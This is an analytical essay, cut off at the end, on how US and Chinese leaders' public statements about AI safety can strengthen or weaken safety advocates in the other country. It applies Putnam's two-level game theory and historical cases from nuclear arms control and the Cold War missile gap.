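# How a Rival Country's Statements Strengthen or Weaken AI Safety Advocates at Home

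## The question, the people involved and the kinds of evidence

The United States and China develop most of the world's leading AI systems. In both countries, some people argue for limits on the technology, and they are eventually asked what the other country will do. Their answer depends heavily on what the rival's leaders, officials and companies have said. A speech in one country can therefore help either side of the debate in the other.

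On 19 November 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were in Shenzhen, China, for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told the other leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" of AI, as Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reported. Later that day, Xi told Trump that China and the United States should coordinate more closely to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Yang and Wang (2026) reported this for Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump").

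How did Xi's statement affect Americans who want safeguards on AI? A senator could quote it to colleagues who think China will never accept a limit. An opponent could reply that the senator was repeating Beijing's talking points. It is also quite possible that the statement had no effect, since it was one sentence at the end of a long paragraph about Taiwan, trade, drugs and telecom fraud, and it did not mention a specific institution, date or measure.

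The two men also differed less sharply than it seems. In the same speech, Trump said that AI had "bad elements" that need careful management. Xi used the summit to call for wider adoption of AI and described it as an engine of growth, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Yang and Wang also report that Trump asked Xi for more cooperation on "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI. Someone who read only the Chinese account would have thought the two presidents broadly agreed.

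### Who the safety advocates are

Safety advocates are officials, researchers, legislators and campaigners who argue inside their own country for limits or safeguards on advanced AI. Many of them want restraint, which means accepting a limit on one's own development or use of a technology, alone or by agreement. Hawks favour confronting the rival country and doves favour cooperating with it. In the United States, not all safety advocates are doves.

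Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont fits the assumption. Before Trump and Xi met in May 2026, his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* asked the two leaders to let scientists share technical information and draw up "redlines" for dangerous AI behaviour, and to work towards a treaty banning superintelligence. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana does not fit it. "We are in an AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party," he said in *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which announced a bill to keep advanced chips from China's military and surveillance agencies. Nine days later he wrote to five senior officials about the security risks of advanced AI, in a letter his office published as *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026). That September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for both a global slowdown and US action to curb China's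 AI capabilities. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported the Chinese foreign ministry's angry response.

The rest of the American camp is just as mixed. Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have proposed restricting AI in fields like medicine and banking, but when Sanders held a panel with Chinese scientists in April 2026, Responsible Statecraft counted him as the only prominent politician calling for serious international cooperation. The camp also includes the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who both said that the United States and China must pace the technology. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) found both presidents apparently uninterested. Among campaign groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter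 pressing the government to explain how it reviews powerful models before release, and another nonprofit, Protect Democracy, went to court for the document, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Inside the government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute) tests models for dangerous abilities.

In China most of the prominent advocates work inside the state or in institutions close to it. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* *Institute*, profile four of them:

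- Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing and China's only winner of the Turing Award, the field's highest honour.
- Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet.
- Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who leads a Tsinghua centre on international security.
- Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who sits on a national committee on AI governance and directs a safety institute in Beijing.

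These people can be blunt in public, but they influence policy by giving advice. Yao told a conference in Shanghai in 2024, "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." Xi sent him a public letter of praise the same year. Singer and colleagues explain that academics are among the main channels for policy ideas in China, and that university presidents are generally party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national goals.

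Companies and regulators take part as well. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, includes contributions from staff of Huawei and the security firm 360, scholars from state academies and several foreigners. A national standards committee, TC260, has warned that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

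An advocate who works inside the state has better access to leaders but fewer other ways to press a case. Xue can put an argument to the State Council that an American campaigner would need months of lobbying to get heard. But an American who fails to persuade the White House can turn to Congress, the newspapers or a judge, as Protect Democracy did, while a Chinese adviser whose superiors have stopped listening has few such alternatives. Losing standing probably harms the Chinese adviser more, and it is much harder for outsiders to see.

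### Whose words, and what the speaker does

A rival country's "statements" come from very different sources. A statement by a president or a ministry commits the government, if only loosely. State media publish both official statements and commentary that no official has signed, and the two are not clearly separated. Xi's remark in Shenzhen, for example, came out as a Xinhua dispatch, which China's internet regulator then posted on its own website. A company's promise binds the company at most. A government can also spread messages covertly through false accounts or hired writers, so that listeners do not know who is behind them. If listeners find out later, the people who unknowingly repeated the message may suffer for it.

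Officials from the same government can also send different messages. In September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American debate about AI's dangers "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Two months later, Xi asked for coordination in Shenzhen. American hawks and doves can each find a genuine Chinese quotation that suits them.

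Translation adds to the possible meanings because the Chinese word *anquan*, which Xi used, covers both safety and security. Singer and colleagues often translate it as "safety/security". Chinese rules on *anquan* have mostly dealt with politically sensitive content. An American who takes "AI safety" to mean keeping machines from escaping human control may therefore read more into the phrase than a Chinese official meant, although Xi explicitly mentioned human control in Shenzhen.

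Actions need to be considered separately from statements. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) observes that Chinese warnings about catastrophic risk have so far appeared only in non-binding documents. Chinese companies have also signed safety commitments, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had carried out the pledges that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, though it added that compliance was patchy everywhere. American statements and actions also diverge. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reported that in the week when Trump proposed cooperation on "super intelligence", his administration closed a loophole that had given Chinese firms remote access to advanced American chips. A Chinese official assessing Trump's offer would surely have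 taken that decision into account.

### The argument in five premises

The hopeful view is that when a rival calls for safety, people calling for safety at home gain by it. Political scientists call any such effect of foreign words or deeds on domestic opinion reverberation. Spelled out, the hopeful view is an argument with five premises. A rival's safety statement strengthens advocates if:

1. it reaches the people who decide;
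2. those people believe it, or can use it;
3. they think the rival's conduct bears on their own choice;
4. advocates can cite it without losing standing; and
5. advocates have access to decisions.

None of these can be taken for granted, starting with whether anyone hears the statement. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that the Chinese government announced a new US-China dialogue on AI safety as a formal summit result, while the American government at first issued no matching statement. A congressional aide who followed only American announcements could have missed the news.

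Listeners can use a statement without trusting it, so whether they believe it matters less than one might expect. According to the text from his office, Senator Banks asked in his letter which AI policies the United States would want to pursue on its own for security reasons and should also raise with China "even if we knew they would cheat". For such policies, a Chinese statement of interest is a reason to open a conversation, even before anyone knows whether it is sincere.

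The same question affects how much the premise about the rival's conduct matters. If a safeguard is worth having whatever China does, then nothing China says should count for or against it. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns for AI safety, makes this argument about chatbots that harm children. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reported that he told the Sanders panel it "makes absolutely no sense" to legalise such harm because of China. The rival's conduct matters much more to people who accept the race narrative, the claim that the two countries are in a contest for AI dominance that the slower one will lose. This puts the premises in tension, because somebody who fears losing a race to China has the most to gain from a credible Chinese promise to slow down but is probably also the least likely to believe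 one.

Sanders's panel tested the premise about standing. He had invited Chinese scientists, including Xue Lan, to the Capitol, and Fox News covered the plan as a "schmooze" that had set off a backlash. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Semafor reported Sanders's reply that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones. Other advocates distance themselves from China before they face such criticism. In the same Axios article, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which courts conservative audiences, said, "Obviously the CCP is our adversary."

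Advocates' access to senators varies. At the Senate's AI forums in 2023, senators asked the technology executives present which rules they could accept. Sanders later arranged a private briefing for senators by Tegmark, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, with no speaker scheduled from the large AI companies, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. A helpful statement from Xi is more useful to advocates who get such meetings.

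If some of the premises fail, the statement is wasted, but if others fail, it harms advocates. It is wasted if nobody hears it or if advocates have no access to decision-makers. If citing it damages advocates' standing, it leaves them worse off than if the rival had said nothing. It can do similar damage if listeners think the appeal is a trick to slow them down and become suspicious of everyone who repeats it.

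### What each kind of evidence can show

Evidence on these premises comes mainly from survey experiments, from archives and memoirs, and from the timing of events.

In a survey experiment, researchers assign respondents at random to read different texts. Suppose a thousand Americans read that Xi wants AI kept under human control, and another thousand read nothing about China. If 56 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second support a limit on AI, the six-point difference estimates the statement's effect, with a margin of error of a little over four points either way. No other method isolates the effect of words so well. It can directly measure belief and whether people think the rival's conduct matters. Researchers can also test standing by attributing the same proposal to a senator who quotes Xi and to one who does not. But they ensure that everyone assigned the statement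 sees it, while in real life getting it heard is much of the difficulty. Respondents also rarely hear the other side's reply. Most are members of the public, who may not react as a national security official would, and in China some will give the answer that seems safe.

Archives and memoirs give more direct evidence of how a decision was made. Minutes and memoranda can show that an official brought up a foreign speech in a closed meeting, who objected, and what the leader did next. But officials also quote foreign speeches to justify choices they have already made, and people who write memoirs tend to overstate their influence. Governments also release official records late and selectively.

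For AI the archives are mostly still closed, so researchers rely on interviews and published documents. Singer and colleagues used dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of media and party documents to study the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that serves as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. They describe how a foreign example gave Chinese advocates an opening. Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023. Yao and a colleague publicly urged China to found its own in July 2024, as ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* recounts, and the association made its debut in Paris in February 2025. Singer and colleagues read a speech by Xi as a sign that the group may be influencing the leadership, but they also say that the government's backing probably came mostly from a wish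 to take part in global discussions. The association's role fits that explanation, since it represents China abroad and does not itself test Chinese models.

Timing is the easiest evidence to gather and the easiest to misuse. It can show that a statement did not cause an event. Trump spoke against regulation before he met Xi that afternoon, so Xi's appeal at their meeting cannot have provoked the speech. The appeal cannot have produced the new chip rule either, because the rule came out earlier in the week. Timing is far worse at showing that a statement did have an effect, because other events could explain the same change. That same week, a scandal over the former Nvidia chief Jensen Huang's relationship with a woman under investigation for possible links to Chinese intelligence had emboldened China hawks in Congress, Business Standard reported. If American advocates lost influence in late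 November, the scandal would explain it at least as well as anything Xi said. If they gained influence, a researcher would have to separate the effect of Xi's words from that of his September agreement with Trump to set up an AI safety channel, which CBS News covered in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The best-documented cases come from nuclear arms control rather than AI. Those cases are old enough that historians have read some of the papers from both sides, and they can sometimes check whether a conciliatory speech in Moscow came up in the Washington meetings it was supposed to have influenced.

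## Two-level games: how foreign words change what is acceptable at home

The standard account of how foreign words affect domestic decisions grew out of a negotiation about growth and oil. In July 1978 the leaders of the main Western economies met in Bonn. The United States wanted West Germany and Japan to spend more to help other economies recover. The Germans and Japanese answered that careful managers should not have to bail out spendthrifts, and the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, complained about how much oil the Americans imported. They still reached a deal. Schmidt accepted a stimulus worth 1 per cent of national output, and the Japanese prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, promised new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth. President Jimmy Carter promised to lift price controls on American oil, which had kept it cheap and encouraged people to use more. The governments kept almost all of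 these promises.

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) found that such a deal had become politically possible because a faction in each country already wanted what the foreigners were demanding but was too weak to win alone. Officials in Schmidt's office had argued privately for a stimulus, against the finance ministry and the central bank. Schmidt acted reluctant in public and let the other leaders push him into a policy he favoured. In Japan, the trade ministry and its business allies used American pressure as an argument against the finance ministry. One finance official there attributed the outcome to "seventy percent foreign pressure". American negotiators invited foreign colleagues to press the United States harder on oil imports, because Carter's closest political aides opposed lifting the controls. Supporters and opponents of decontrol later agreed that the Bonn promise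 had been central to the administration's internal debate that winter and had helped decide it.

Putnam concluded that none of these policies would have passed without foreign pressure, at least on that scale and at that time, and that the pressure would have failed without the domestic factions. Safety advocates who quote a rival's leader hope to combine foreign pressure and domestic support in the same way. But the comparison is limited, because Schmidt, Fukuda and Carter were allies exchanging promises about economic policy.

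### Two tables

In Putnam's two-level game, each leader plays at two tables. Foreign leaders sit at the international table, and party figures, government agencies, interest groups and the leader's own political advisers sit at the domestic one. A move that makes sense at one table can be disastrous at the other. Leaders can tell the two tables slightly different things for a while, but both eventually face the same outcome, such as whether oil prices rise.

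An international agreement needs ratification at home, which in Putnam's sense covers any decision required to endorse it or carry it out. Examples include a two-thirds vote in the US Senate and trade unions' cooperation with an austerity programme that would collapse without it. Both countries have to approve the same text, so any amendment reopens the talks. People at home must therefore choose between the agreement and no agreement, even if they can think of better terms.

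A country's win-set is the set of all agreements that would gain ratification there. Two governments can reach a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap, and larger win-sets are more likely to overlap. Before the Falklands war of 1982, Britain and Argentina drafted several tentative agreements, but each was rejected in one capital or the other for domestic reasons.

A small win-set can still be an advantage in bargaining. Suppose two countries are dividing 100 units. Country A's legislature will accept any share of at least 30, and country B's will let A have up to 70, so any share for A between 30 and 70 is possible. If A now requires a larger majority and its minimum rises to 50, any deal will give A between 50 and 70. If the minimum rises to 75, no deal is possible. Carter's negotiators used this kind of leverage on Panama, warning its government that any new canal treaty had to satisfy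 67 senators. The drawback is that foreigners start to doubt whether the leader can deliver anything. Putnam calls it involuntary defection when a leader makes a sincere promise and then cannot get it ratified.

Darnton (2020) points out in *Public Diplomacy and International Conflict Resolution* that leaders gain from strengthening supporters of cooperation in the rival's country and from weakening those in their own. A president who wants to bargain hard with Beijing over AI may find a hawkish Senate useful, and may do little to help American safety advocates even while praising Chinese ones.

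### Deals and messages

Foreign governments can change what is acceptable at home by offering something in return. Suppose most members of Congress oppose higher oil prices, but some would accept them in exchange for more jobs in export industries. They cannot arrange that trade among themselves, because the jobs depend on growth in Germany. A president who gets Germany to stimulate its economy can offer them the trade. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage, which creates a new option without changing anyone's preferences.

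Reverberation works by changing opinion instead. Dieter Hiss, a German official who prepared the Bonn summit, wrote that summits change policy only when they sway the public or political groups. He thought this was often enough to provide "a bare majority for the previously stymied actions of a strong minority". On this account, a strong minority must already exist. That should worry Americans who want a deal with China on AI, since so few prominent politicians support them.

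Putnam gives two reasons why people might change their minds when they learn what foreigners want. Offending other countries can do harm, especially to banks and companies that do business abroad. And when people are unsure which policy is right, a message from abroad can count as evidence. One reluctant German came to accept the stimulus because "even the Bank for International Settlements" supported it. This cautious organisation of central bankers usually advised against such measures, so its support was persuasive. Other people used foreign statements without finding them persuasive. An aide to Schmidt privately described one argument based on a summit communiqué as "not intellectually valid, but politically useful".

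Foreign pressure can also cause a backlash, which Putnam calls negative reverberation. He expected this more often when the audience sees the foreign source as an adversary. He also thought persuasion works best between countries with close relations, and probably more often in economic talks than in military ones. By all of these criteria, the United States and China are poorly placed to persuade each other about AI.

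Putnam nevertheless thought backlash was less common overall, because governments avoid public pressure when they know it will backfire. I find this only partly convincing.

Putnam himself says that governments judge each other's politics poorly, and that most American officials at Bonn did not understand the game Schmidt was playing. Governments cannot avoid a backlash they fail to foresee. If they do hold back when pressure looks unlikely to work, the historical record contains mostly promising attempts, and its success rate will overstate how well foreign pressure works in general.

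### A worked example

In a hypothetical country, five blocs have a say over a limit on AI, and three of them must agree. For one bloc, restraint is worth +4 if the rival reciprocates and −6 if it does not. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the bloc thinks the chance of reciprocation is *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 6, on average. The bloc therefore supports restraint only if it puts the chance above 0.6.

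Other blocs have other stakes. In general the threshold is the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible gain and the possible loss. A bloc that stands to gain 7 or lose 3 has a threshold of 0.3, while one that stands to gain 1 or lose 9 has a threshold of 0.9. Suppose that all five blocs share the same belief about the rival:

| Bloc | Threshold | Belief of 0.5 | Belief of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
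| A | 0.3 | supports | supports |
| B | 0.45 | supports | supports |
| C | 0.6 | opposes | supports |
| D | 0.7 | opposes | opposes |
| E | 0.9 | opposes | opposes |
| Result | | fails, 2 to 3 | passes, 3 to 2 |

A foreign statement that raises the shared belief from 0.5 to 0.65 changes the result, even though it wins over only bloc C. Most changes in belief don't affect the result. A rise from 0.46 to 0.59 leaves restraint one vote short, and so would a speech that completely convinced A and B but left C unmoved. A survey experiment that reports only the average change in belief could easily miss this. How far a statement can move belief depends largely on whether an insincere rival could also have made it.

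Synergistic linkage changes the threshold without changing belief. If the rival adds a trade concession that is worth 2 to bloc C whether or not the rival keeps its promise on AI, C's payoffs become +6 if the promise is kept and −4 if it is broken. C's threshold falls to 0.4, so restraint passes at the original belief of 0.5.

By the same arithmetic, a friendly statement can do harm. Suppose that after the rival's leader speaks, anyone who backs restraint looks like the rival's ally, and that this lowers each of bloc C's payoffs by 1 unit, to +3 and −7. Its threshold then rises to 0.7. The speech has raised belief to 0.65, which would have been enough before but is now too low, so restraint still fails.

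A domestic group that expects to gain from a safeguard even if the rival country does nothing doesn't need any assurance from the rival before supporting it. Max Tegmark, for example, expects to gain from rules on chatbots even without action by the rival.

### The missiles in Europe

Putnam said little about who influences whom. Knopf (1993), in *Beyond two-level games*, tried to fill this gap by studying the negotiations over intermediate-range nuclear missiles in Europe. In 1979 the NATO governments decided to deploy new American missiles there while seeking arms control talks with the Soviet Union. According to *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision*, the governments lacked the political will to rule out the "zero option", under which arms control would make the new missiles unnecessary. Large protests followed in Western Europe, and in 1981 the United States proposed the zero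 option.

Knopf separates three routes by which people in one country can affect decisions in another:

- On the transgovernmental route, officials work with officials abroad, for example when one government encourages a faction inside another.
- On the transnational route, private groups work with private groups abroad.
- On the cross-level route, private groups or the public in one country interact with the government of another.

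Knopf argues that European protesters put pressure on their own governments, which then pressed the Americans, and also directly strengthened some positions in the Reagan administration's internal debates. He interviewed 23 American officials about domestic influences on arms control, and 17 of them brought up the missile talks or European pressure without prompting. This is good evidence that the protests were on officials' minds, but weaker evidence that they changed the decision, since people remember a negotiation differently once it has succeeded.

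Most of this pressure came from allied citizens and governments. Soviet involvement made some American officials more suspicious. In his memoirs, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger listed Soviet help for the demonstrators and Soviet "manipulation of Western public opinion" among the main American concerns.

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had more success after 1985. West Germany's opposition Social Democrats warmly welcomed his acceptance of the zero option. Putnam observed that by early 1987, European publics were more willing than their leaders to accept his missile offer. Washington was also divided. Secretary of State George Shultz recalled that Reagan was committed to a world without nuclear weapons and that his advisers "were determined to turn him away from that course". Knopf argues that this disagreement hardly mattered until a possible Soviet partner appeared. Gorbachev's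 offers made it possible for Reagan to act on a view he already held but most of his staff opposed.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in December 1987. It banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries eliminated 2,692 of them, according to Brookings (2016).

In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018), Knopf looked back on his research and concluded that protest can put arms control on the agenda and help a treaty through ratification, but has little influence on the details negotiated in between. The American campaign for a nuclear freeze never won one, but it pushed the Reagan administration into talks earlier than planned. The West German movement failed to stop the missiles, though *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace* credits it with turning the public further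 towards peace.

*Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), a collection edited by Peter Evans, Harold Jacobson and Putnam, tested the theory on eleven cases. Its findings on attempts to influence another country's politics are mixed. The most encouraging case is the peace between Egypt and Israel. In Darnton's summary of that chapter, reverberation was critical to how the concessions of Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, led to the Camp David accords of 1978. Sadat was an adversary speaking to a public that had fought his army five years earlier. In his conclusion, Evans identified conditions under which alliances between groups in different countries made a difference, but he excluded security issues. Knopf thinks the missile talks prove Evans wrong about that. Knopf also objects that the project concentrated on what heads of government can do and neglected what domestic groups can start themselves,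 which is a serious gap for anyone interested in safety advocates.

### Ratification in a one-party state

Putnam's argument may also apply to China, because he thought that ratification need not be democratic. In 1930, for example, Japan's constitution, as people then interpreted it, gave the military a special role in approving a naval treaty with Britain and the United States. Ratification depends on who can block a policy, whether or not anybody votes.

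In China the national legislature's standing committee formally ratifies treaties, but it does not overrule the Party leadership, so the approval that matters comes earlier. A limit on AI would need the Party leadership's endorsement and could also need the consent of the foreign ministry, the ministries responsible for industry and technology, the internet regulator and the security services. Any limit that affected weapons would also involve the military, which answers to the Party's Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi. Putnam's definition of ratification includes carrying out a policy, so a ministry that agrees to a limit in a meeting and then delays acting on it has in effect refused to ratify it.

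The level of belief needed for restraint depends on the rule for combining these views. Suppose the five blocs in the worked example are Chinese institutions. If three are enough, the belief must be above 0.6. If all five must agree, it must be above 0.9, which hardly any foreign speech could achieve. If Xi can impose a decision, only his threshold counts. Outsiders rarely know which rule applies, and it probably varies with the subject. A summit statement about human control needs much less consent than a limit on military systems.

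Scholars disagree about how much the theory has to change for such governments. Drezner, in *The Interaction of International and Domestic Institutions*, allows that in some totalitarian states the people who propose a policy and the people who approve it want such similar things that separating them adds nothing, but he thinks such states are increasingly rare. Kaarbo, in *The domestic politics of international negotiations*, reviewed existing case studies and found that the game differs across political systems. Boyer and Trumbore (2000), in *International Crisis Decisionmaking as a Two-Level Process*, extended the approach to international crises involving all types of government.

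Putnam argues that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship cannot easily claim that domestic pressure prevents a concession. A Yugoslav negotiator once remarked that Marshal Tito's government could "always influence public opinion if it wants to". If a Chinese official said that the military would never accept an inspection, many Americans would assume that Beijing itself did not want one. If the official were telling the truth, China would have a small win-set without the bargaining advantage that usually comes with it, and American hawks would see another example of Chinese bad faith.

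Foreign statements also influence Chinese decisions, though less through public opinion than in Bonn and more through advisers such as Xue Lan and Andrew Yao. An American official who wanted to help these advisers would have trouble finding out which ministry was undecided, let alone what would persuade it.

Darnton studied a case in which both governments were military regimes. In 1976 and 1977 Oscar Camilión, Argentina's ambassador to Brazil, tried to build Brazilian support for settling a dispute over dams on the Paraná river. Conditions were good, since the two regimes had similar ideologies, were not fighting over territory, and had not fought each other for generations. Camilión still failed to get negotiations started, and he nearly lost his job at least twice. Darnton blames divisions in the Argentine government, which sent Brazil mixed messages, and a publicity campaign that Brazil's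 leaders launched in reply, rather than the Brazilian public.

The two countries did overcome their rivalry by 1980, and Camilión claimed credit for it in his memoirs. His correspondence with Buenos Aires shows that his campaign contributed very little. Without those records, the timing would have made him look successful. Mixed messages caused him trouble, and both Washington and Beijing have sent mixed messages about AI too.

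### What the theory leaves out

Putnam's framework explains little about where preferences come from. He acknowledged that any testable version would need a theory of domestic politics, and he was willing to combine the framework with anything from Marxism to the study of bureaucratic rivalries. In the worked example, the result depends mostly on the payoffs of +4 and −6, which are assumed. A defence ministry might fear unreciprocated restraint because of intelligence about the rival, because its budget depends on the competition, or because its officials have heard the race narrative for years. It would respond differently to a foreign speech in each case. Drezner similarly considers reverberation underspecified, and asks how exactly foreigners persuade domestic groups to change their minds.

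Other critics doubt the framework's assumptions about leaders and negotiations. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (2010) uses archival research on the Vietnam talks to challenge Putnam's view that leaders bargain abroad with domestic politics in mind. *Analysis of International Negotiations*, which draws on Argentina's dealings with the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund, warns that the framework can oversimplify particular cases.

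Analysts can also too easily explain any outcome afterwards. If safety advocates gain ground after a Chinese speech, an analyst can call it positive reverberation. If they lose ground, the analyst can call it negative, and if nothing happens, the analyst can say the speech did not reach the undecided bloc. Analysts can avoid this only by committing in advance to specific claims, such as which bloc is undecided and what would move it. Putnam suggested such a test. If he is right, we would expect governments to aim their concessions and threats at wavering groups in the other country, even when a different offer would be worth more to that country as a whole.

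Gorbachev and Sadat seem to count against his prediction about adversaries, since both led adversaries and both helped the people on the other side who wanted agreement. But Sadat flew to Jerusalem and Gorbachev agreed to destroy his own missiles, and these concessions were much more generous than most of what rival governments say about each other.

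## Threats and boasts: how hostile words help the other side's hawks

Rival governments threaten each other, boast about their weapons or call each other evil more often than they make offers like Gorbachev's or Sadat's. A hostile statement is any threat, boast of strength or condemnation that people in one country take as expressing a rival country's policy. It can help their country's hawks by making the rival seem stronger and more hostile, and by making local doves look naive.

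In the earlier example, Bloc C stood to gain 4 or lose 6, so it backed restraint only if it put the chance of reciprocation above 0.6. Signs of ill will lower its estimate of that chance. Signs of strength can increase the loss from being cheated, and if that loss grows from 6 to 8, the threshold rises to about 0.67. But a frightening rival can also make a mutual limit more valuable. If the gain grows to 8 as well, the threshold falls to 0.5. A boast about weapons can therefore help people who want a treaty, as long as the rival still looks willing to sign one.

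The charge of naivety hurt the Soviet premier Georgy Malenkov, who wanted to cut military spending. In March 1954 he said that nuclear war would mean "the destruction of world civilization". He reversed himself the next month, as Mihalka (1982) recounts in *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981*. Nikita Khrushchev argued that calls for more consumer goods were "particularly intolerable" while the imperialist powers were making "wild preparations for war", and Malenkov lost office in February 1955. The American threat may have been mostly a convenient argument in a power struggle, since Khrushchev later described nuclear war in much the same terms.

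### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Soviet leader, Khrushchev, talked about missiles constantly for the next two years. *Khrushchev on Nuclear Strategy* (Gallagher and Southard, 1960), a secret CIA study, collected his statements. He told the American publisher William Randolph Hearst Jr. in November 1957, "We now possess the absolute weapon." In February 1959 he announced "serial production" of ICBMs. In January 1960 he said his country was "several years ahead" of others in mass-producing them.

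Khrushchev had almost none. The first Soviet ICBM went on combat duty that same month, and the Soviet Union had deployed only two by the end of the year, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The United States had an operational ICBM from September 1959 and had at least as many as the Soviet Union throughout the supposed gap. When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied, "The important thing was that Americans believed in our power."

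Many Americans believed in the missile gap. In October 1960 John F. Kennedy, the Democratic candidate for president, said on television that the Soviets were "going to be ahead of us" in missiles. He won a very close election. Officials began to play down the gap within weeks after he took office, but the American build-up continued, and Mihalka counts it among the results of Khrushchev's bragging.

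Khrushchev's boasts were only part of the cause. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA retrospective by Bird and Bird, also blames Soviet secrecy, poor American intelligence, biased analysis and the real success of the Soviet tests. The CIA's own forecasts suggest that its analysts did not take Khrushchev at his word. In late 1957 they expected 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960. By early 1960 his claims had become bolder, but the analysts expected only 36 by the end of that year.

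The Air Force first forecast 500 Soviet missiles, and its estimates stayed well above the CIA's. It also stood to gain if the threat looked larger, as did the Democrats. Day points out in *Of myths and missiles* that satellites did not settle the size of the Soviet force until late 1961, so Air Force generals could still argue for the worst case before then. Khrushchev's boast probably most helped people who already wanted more missiles, because they could quote it and nobody could yet disprove it.

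Someone who read all his statements would have been less alarmed. He admitted that the Soviet Union would suffer "great calamities" in a nuclear war, and Gallagher and Southard found that he had never claimed an advantage large enough to win one. They thought he was content with a stalemate. But their study was secret, so people who read his boasts in the newspapers could not see it.

Khrushchev was also answering American boasts. In May 1959 he told a group of Florida businessmen that when American generals talked of destroying the Soviet Union in half an hour, he had to reply in kind. This explanation was self-serving, but he had been complaining about such speeches since at least May 1957, before the first successful Soviet ICBM test.

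### Richard Pipes and Team B

By the mid-1970s the United States could count Soviet missile silos by satellite, and the debate was now about what Soviet leaders wanted the missiles for. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let panels of outside experts write a rival assessment from the same secret intelligence his analysts used. These outsiders became known as Team B. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on Soviet objectives.

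Pipes's panel accused the CIA of counting hardware while neglecting what Soviet leaders and officers wrote about war. It in effect called the agency's analysts naive by accusing them of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that the Soviets thought like Americans. The panel concluded that Moscow was seeking superiority and the ability to win a nuclear war. Pipes took the argument to the public in July 1977 in a *Commentary* essay, "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War".

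Khrushchev had aimed his boasts at Americans, but Soviet officers wrote most of these writings for other officers, which made them seem more candid. But officers in most countries study how to win the wars they might have to fight, whether or not their governments want war. When the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev publicly denied seeking superiority in January 1977, American hawks treated the denial as propaganda and put more trust in officers' articles about winning.

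The panel's conclusions reached the press in December 1976. Pipes and another member, Paul Nitze, were active in the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned against the SALT II arms treaty. Pipes joined Ronald Reagan's National Security Council staff in 1981. Officials there still found Khrushchev's old boasts useful. In October 1983, one of them sent a colleague a recommendation for Mihalka's essay, which treats the boasts as part of a long Soviet policy of deception.

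The Soviet writings cannot have turned Team B into hawks, because the organisers had deliberately chosen people known for a gloomier view of the Soviet threat. Pipes's quotations helped hawks explain what the Soviet build-up was for, but the build-up would have worried Americans anyway. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), the Soviet Union first deployed a missile with several independently aimed warheads in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year. Some intelligence projections reached 14,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 then ended any chance that the Senate would approve SALT II.

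### The "axis of evil"

On 29 January 2002 President George W. Bush told Congress that Iran, Iraq, North Korea and their terrorist allies formed an "axis of evil". Iran's president, Mohammad Khatami, was a reformer who had won two elections by large margins and called for a dialogue among civilisations. Weeks earlier, Iranian diplomats had helped the United States set up a new government in Afghanistan.

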